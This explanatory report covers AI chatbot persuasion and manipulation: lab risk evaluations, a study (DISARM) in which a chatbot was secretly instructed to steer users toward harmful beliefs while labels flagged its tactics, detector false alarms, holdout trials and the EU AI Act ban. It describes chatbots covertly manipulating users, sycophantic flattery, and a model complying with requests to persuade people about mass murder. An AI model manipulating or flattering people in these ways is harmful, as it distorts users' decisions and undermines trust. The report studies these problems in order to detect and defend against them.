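Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports a maximum odds ratio of 3.6 for belief change compared with a control group that used no AI, the same as for the previous version, Gemini 3 Pro. If 30% of the control group changed their minds, for example, an odds ratio of 3.6 would mean that about 61% of the chatbot users did. Google reports that the result was below the alert threshold but doesn't give a number for the threshold, so outsiders can't tell how close the model came.

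The framework also does not guarantee that outsiders will check. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, criticises Google for promising to involve external experts only "as needed", without explaining when that would be or what information they would get. Outside testers gave Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and threats to democracy, but they measured how often it gave harmful replies, not how those replies affected people.

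### How other companies handle persuasion

OpenAI once treated persuasion as one of four categories of severe risk, but in April 2025 it removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, the document that sets out how it handles such risks. It said it would instead rely on its rules for how models should behave, limits on political campaigning with its products, and investigations of misuse. Anthropic acknowledged the risk of highly persuasive models in the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy but set no threshold, because it thought the ability was not yet well enough understood. xAI assesses harmful manipulation, which its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists alongside cyber attacks and weapons.

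A company that leaves persuasion out of its main framework may still address it elsewhere. According to the GovAI commentary, OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a separate framework to comply with Californian and EU rules. Both have signed the EU's Code of Practice, which commits them to assessing harmful manipulation.

A company can also reduce the risk by training its models to refuse requests for harmful persuasion. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research group FAR.AI, tested how often models tried to persuade someone of something harmful when asked. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 almost never did so on clearly harmful topics, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, including those about mass murder. So the model that Google had tested most carefully for its effect on people was also the one that complied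 most often. An overseer can use measures of both a model's effect on people and how often it refuses, because a weak persuader that never refuses could pose a similar risk to a strong one that nearly always does.

### Why safe, short trials leave gaps

Researchers can't ethically test for the severe harm that Google's threshold describes. Akbulut and colleagues consider it indefensible to cause real harm in an experiment, so they used imaginary investments and small donations. They treat small effects as a possible sign of larger risks, partly because minor harm to many people can add up to serious harm to a society. In March 2026, Google DeepMind was still working out how to study manipulation ethically when more is at stake.

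These trials may overstate or understate an AI's influence. People may be much harder to persuade when their own savings are at risk, but someone who has just had a frightening diagnosis may be easier to influence than a paid volunteer with an imaginary health problem. Trials that last one sitting also miss effects that build up over months. Because Akbulut and colleagues found different results in different countries and subject areas, a UK trial on public policy is a weak basis for approving a model that people in India will ask about medicines.

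Google runs a full assessment before it first releases a new model, but repeats it for a later version only if that version is meaningfully more capable. This leaves another gap, because an update can change how a chatbot influences people without making it more capable. OpenAI's sycophantic update, for example, mainly made GPT-4o agree with people more readily.

### Labels during the conversation

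Another approach is to warn users while the chatbot is trying to influence them. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 488 Americans who asked a chatbot for everyday advice, such as how to manage their money. The chatbot, based on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, had a hidden instruction to steer each person towards a harmful belief. Each participant sent seven to ten messages, and 238 of them used an interface called DISARM that labelled the chatbot's manipulative replies.

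After the chatbot's third reply, these people saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative and a short tutorial on the labels. From then on, a small tag under a reply showed whether it applied emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Clicking on the reply highlighted the phrase that applied the pressure, named the tactic, and explained how it might work on the reader and what hidden aim it might serve. A summary counted the tactics used so far.

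The researchers had first tried a more detailed version on 12 people. It kept a panel of evidence open beside the chat. Most of them found the panel overwhelming and hardly used it, so the final version showed details only on request.

| | No labels | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift towards the chatbot's goal (0–100 scale) | 15.3 | 3.3 |
| Average rise in confidence in one's own rating (0–100 scale) | 11.2 | 10.7 |
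| Trust that the chatbot had good intentions (1–7) | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Rating of the advice as biased (1–7) | 4.3 | 5.6 |

People who saw labels moved 78% less towards the chatbot's goal, an estimated difference between the groups of about 12 points (95% interval roughly 8 to 16). General warnings made no difference with the writing assistants. Labels likely worked better in part because they mark a particular phrase while the person is still deciding what to make of it.

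But the experiment doesn't show that the detailed labels were responsible. Everyone in the labelled group also saw the notice that the chatbot could be manipulative, and the researchers didn't test the notice alone. Some people may also have reported a smaller change because the interface made it clear that being persuaded would be a mistake. Smith and colleagues measured beliefs only once after the conversation, so we don't know whether the protection lasted or whether people would start to ignore the labels after a few weeks.

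People who saw the labels rarely challenged the chatbot's motives. The researchers classified all 1,927 messages from this group and found such challenges in only 4.6% of them. People argued with the substance of the advice in 28.4% and showed no resistance in 40.5%. Those who resisted less tended to move further towards the chatbot's goal (a correlation of 0.28), though this may be because people who were harder to persuade argued more. An overseer looking for complaints about manipulation would have found few, even though the warnings had largely protected the group.

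### When nobody knows which replies are manipulative

In DISARM, the chatbot chose a tactic and a hidden aim, or neither, before writing each reply, and the interface used that plan to make the label, so it didn't have to detect anything. The experiment therefore shows how well warnings can work when the system giving them has access to the chatbot's plan. A company that had deliberately built a manipulative chatbot would be very unlikely to publish such plans, and a chatbot that had learned to flatter people in training might not have any.

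Smith and colleagues also tried to label replies from the text alone. Two of them and a language model independently annotated the same 100 replies. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for agreement at the level of chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The two people's labels had a kappa of 0.35 to 0.49, which is moderate at best. Kappa between the language model and the people was only 0.01 to 0.11, so the model's labels would have been almost useless. A newer or specially trained model might do better, but it would still learn from labels that people often disagree on.

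Even a good detector would raise many false alarms if manipulation were rare. Suppose that 1% of a chatbot's replies are manipulative, and that a detector flags 90% of those and 5% of the honest ones. Out of 10,000 replies:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative (100) | 90 | 10 |
| Honest (9,900) | 495 | 9,405 |

About 85% of the warnings would be on honest replies. The 10 manipulative replies without a warning might also seem more trustworthy than if the service had no labels.

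How much harm a false alarm does depends on how it affects people's response to good advice. DISARM can't show that, because every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot. If the labels made people distrust everything the chatbot said, they would have protected people equally well in this experiment but done harm in a conversation with an honest medical chatbot. Researchers could test this by adding an honest chatbot and putting false labels on some of its replies. If people then ignored good advice, the 78% would partly reflect general suspicion.

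The study found some signs that suspicion of one chatbot spreads to AI assistants in general. Both groups trusted assistants in general less at the end than at the start, and the belief that assistants have their users' best interests in mind fell further among people who had seen labels. However, the researchers asked about this only after telling everyone that the chatbot had been manipulating them, which would make most people more wary with or without labels.

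Smith and colleagues also worry that warning labels could create a "protective honeypot", where people feel safe enough to keep talking to a chatbot they should leave. They suggest ending the conversation or moving the person to a different assistant when the manipulation is severe. A company that can read its model's plan well enough to label a reply correctly would usually do better to block the reply.

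### Measuring effects after release

A company can continue measuring a chatbot's effect after release with a holdout, a small, randomly chosen group of users who keep the old version or go without a new feature for some time. The supplement shop, for instance, could hide its chatbot from 5% of visitors for three months, then compare how much the two groups bought and returned, and survey both on whether they were happy with their choices.

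The shop would learn far more from this than from its logs, provided it measured the right things, which OpenAI didn't do in its trial of the GPT-4o update. In a follow-up survey, the shop could ask people how they were sleeping, whether they regretted a decision, or how often they saw their friends. A few general questions like these would cover more than a search for particular cues.

A trial needs large groups to detect a small effect. A company would need about 14,000 answers from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.034 standard deviations, the size of the covert effect that Velez and colleagues found. If only 5% of people replied, it would have to invite more than half a million. The largest chatbot companies could do this easily, but most academic researchers could not. The result could still be wrong if the chatbot affected who replied, for example by making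 its most attached users more likely to answer.

A holdout also raises ethical problems. A company shouldn't keep people on a version it believes is harmful just to improve an estimate. Users who would let a shop compare two page layouts may not expect a company to test how its chatbot affects their politics or their marriage, so they should have a real chance to refuse.

How much a holdout intrudes on privacy depends on the question. To estimate an average effect, an analyst needs to know only which version each person had and how they answered the survey. Nobody has to read their conversations, so a holdout can be less intrusive than the usual monitoring of transcripts. But the survey answers may concern health or political opinions, and the analyst needs far more data to learn which kinds of people a chatbot harms, or which of its replies cause the harm. To learn that, the analyst has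 to link the survey to what each person told the chatbot, possibly over months.

Those linked records would also be ideal for making a chatbot more persuasive, and Hackenburg and colleagues used data of this kind to do so. A company that collected such data to protect its users could do the same, and might be tempted to if the replies that changed people's minds also increased subscriptions.

Keeping survey answers separate from conversations would make this harder, because a model can't learn which sentences work from averages alone. But a manager who knows that version B changes more minds than version A could still release version B. The safest arrangement is probably for an outside body to hold the data and tell the company only whether an effect exceeds an agreed limit, though the company would still learn a little about what works.

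### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The EU's AI Act makes some manipulation illegal. Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, bans an AI system when all of these conditions hold:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, which work below a person's awareness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
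3. As a result, they make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. That decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation, again with a test of significant harm.

The Act's preamble includes techniques that people notice but can't resist, so the influence need not be hidden. This matches Klenk's view of the guilt trip rather than that of Susser and colleagues. The subliminal part of the ban may matter least in practice, because the evidence for powerful subliminal effects is weak. If an advertiser made a slight change to an image that led people to choose a product 52% of the time instead of 50%, the change might meet the first condition but would be unlikely to meet the last.

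In February 2025 the European Commission published non-binding guidelines on interpreting the ban. Under these guidelines, a system can fall under the ban even if nobody intended the manipulation, for instance because it learned manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback. To decide whether harm is significant, authorities should consider how severe it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether it lasts or can be undone. The ban does not cover ordinary persuasion or lawful advertising.

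The significant-harm test excludes much of what researchers have measured. A companion app that keeps someone talking for an extra 82 seconds is annoying, but a regulator would have to show that such delays add up to serious harm, such as lost sleep or dependence.

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary code that developers of the most capable general-purpose models can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories must assess the risk of harmful manipulation before anyone has been harmed, along with three other risks: cyber attacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The manipulation risk is that a model could help someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of important decision-makers, especially over long conversations in which people can't reasonably detect the influence. Signatories must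 evaluate their models and keep monitoring them after release, but they have considerable freedom in choosing methods. A developer could therefore rely on a count of manipulative cues, which the experiments suggest is a poor guide to effects.

### What evidence a regulator would need

A transcript is good evidence for the first of the four conditions, since it shows whether a chatbot lied or invented a deadline. The third condition is a legal version of the comparison Holland described, and a transcript can't establish it. A regulator would need a control group or something close to one, such as a holdout, a company's own tests of two designs, or sales before and after a sudden change.

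Even a good experiment might not show whether the advice changed a particular customer's decision. In the invented shop, the advice persuaded between 50 and 450 of the 600 buyers, so the chance that it was decisive for a randomly chosen buyer is between 8% and 75%. This uncertainty would be a serious obstacle for someone seeking compensation. It matters less under Article 5, which also covers distortion of a group's behaviour and requires only that harm be likely.

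The regulator would then have to connect the decisions to significant harm. Suppose a gambling app's chatbot urges people who have just lost money to keep playing. Transcripts could show the urging, a randomised test could show that it raised deposits by a fifth, and bank records or a survey could show that many of those people were falling behind on their rent. Each piece of evidence would be weak without the others. The company probably already has the transcripts and test results, so the power to demand internal records, like those in the Amazon case, may help a regulator more than a better classifier would.

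National authorities can fine a company that breaks the ban up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. They do not appear to have publicly penalised any company for manipulation under Article 5 yet, so it is unclear how much proof of an effect they or the courts will require.
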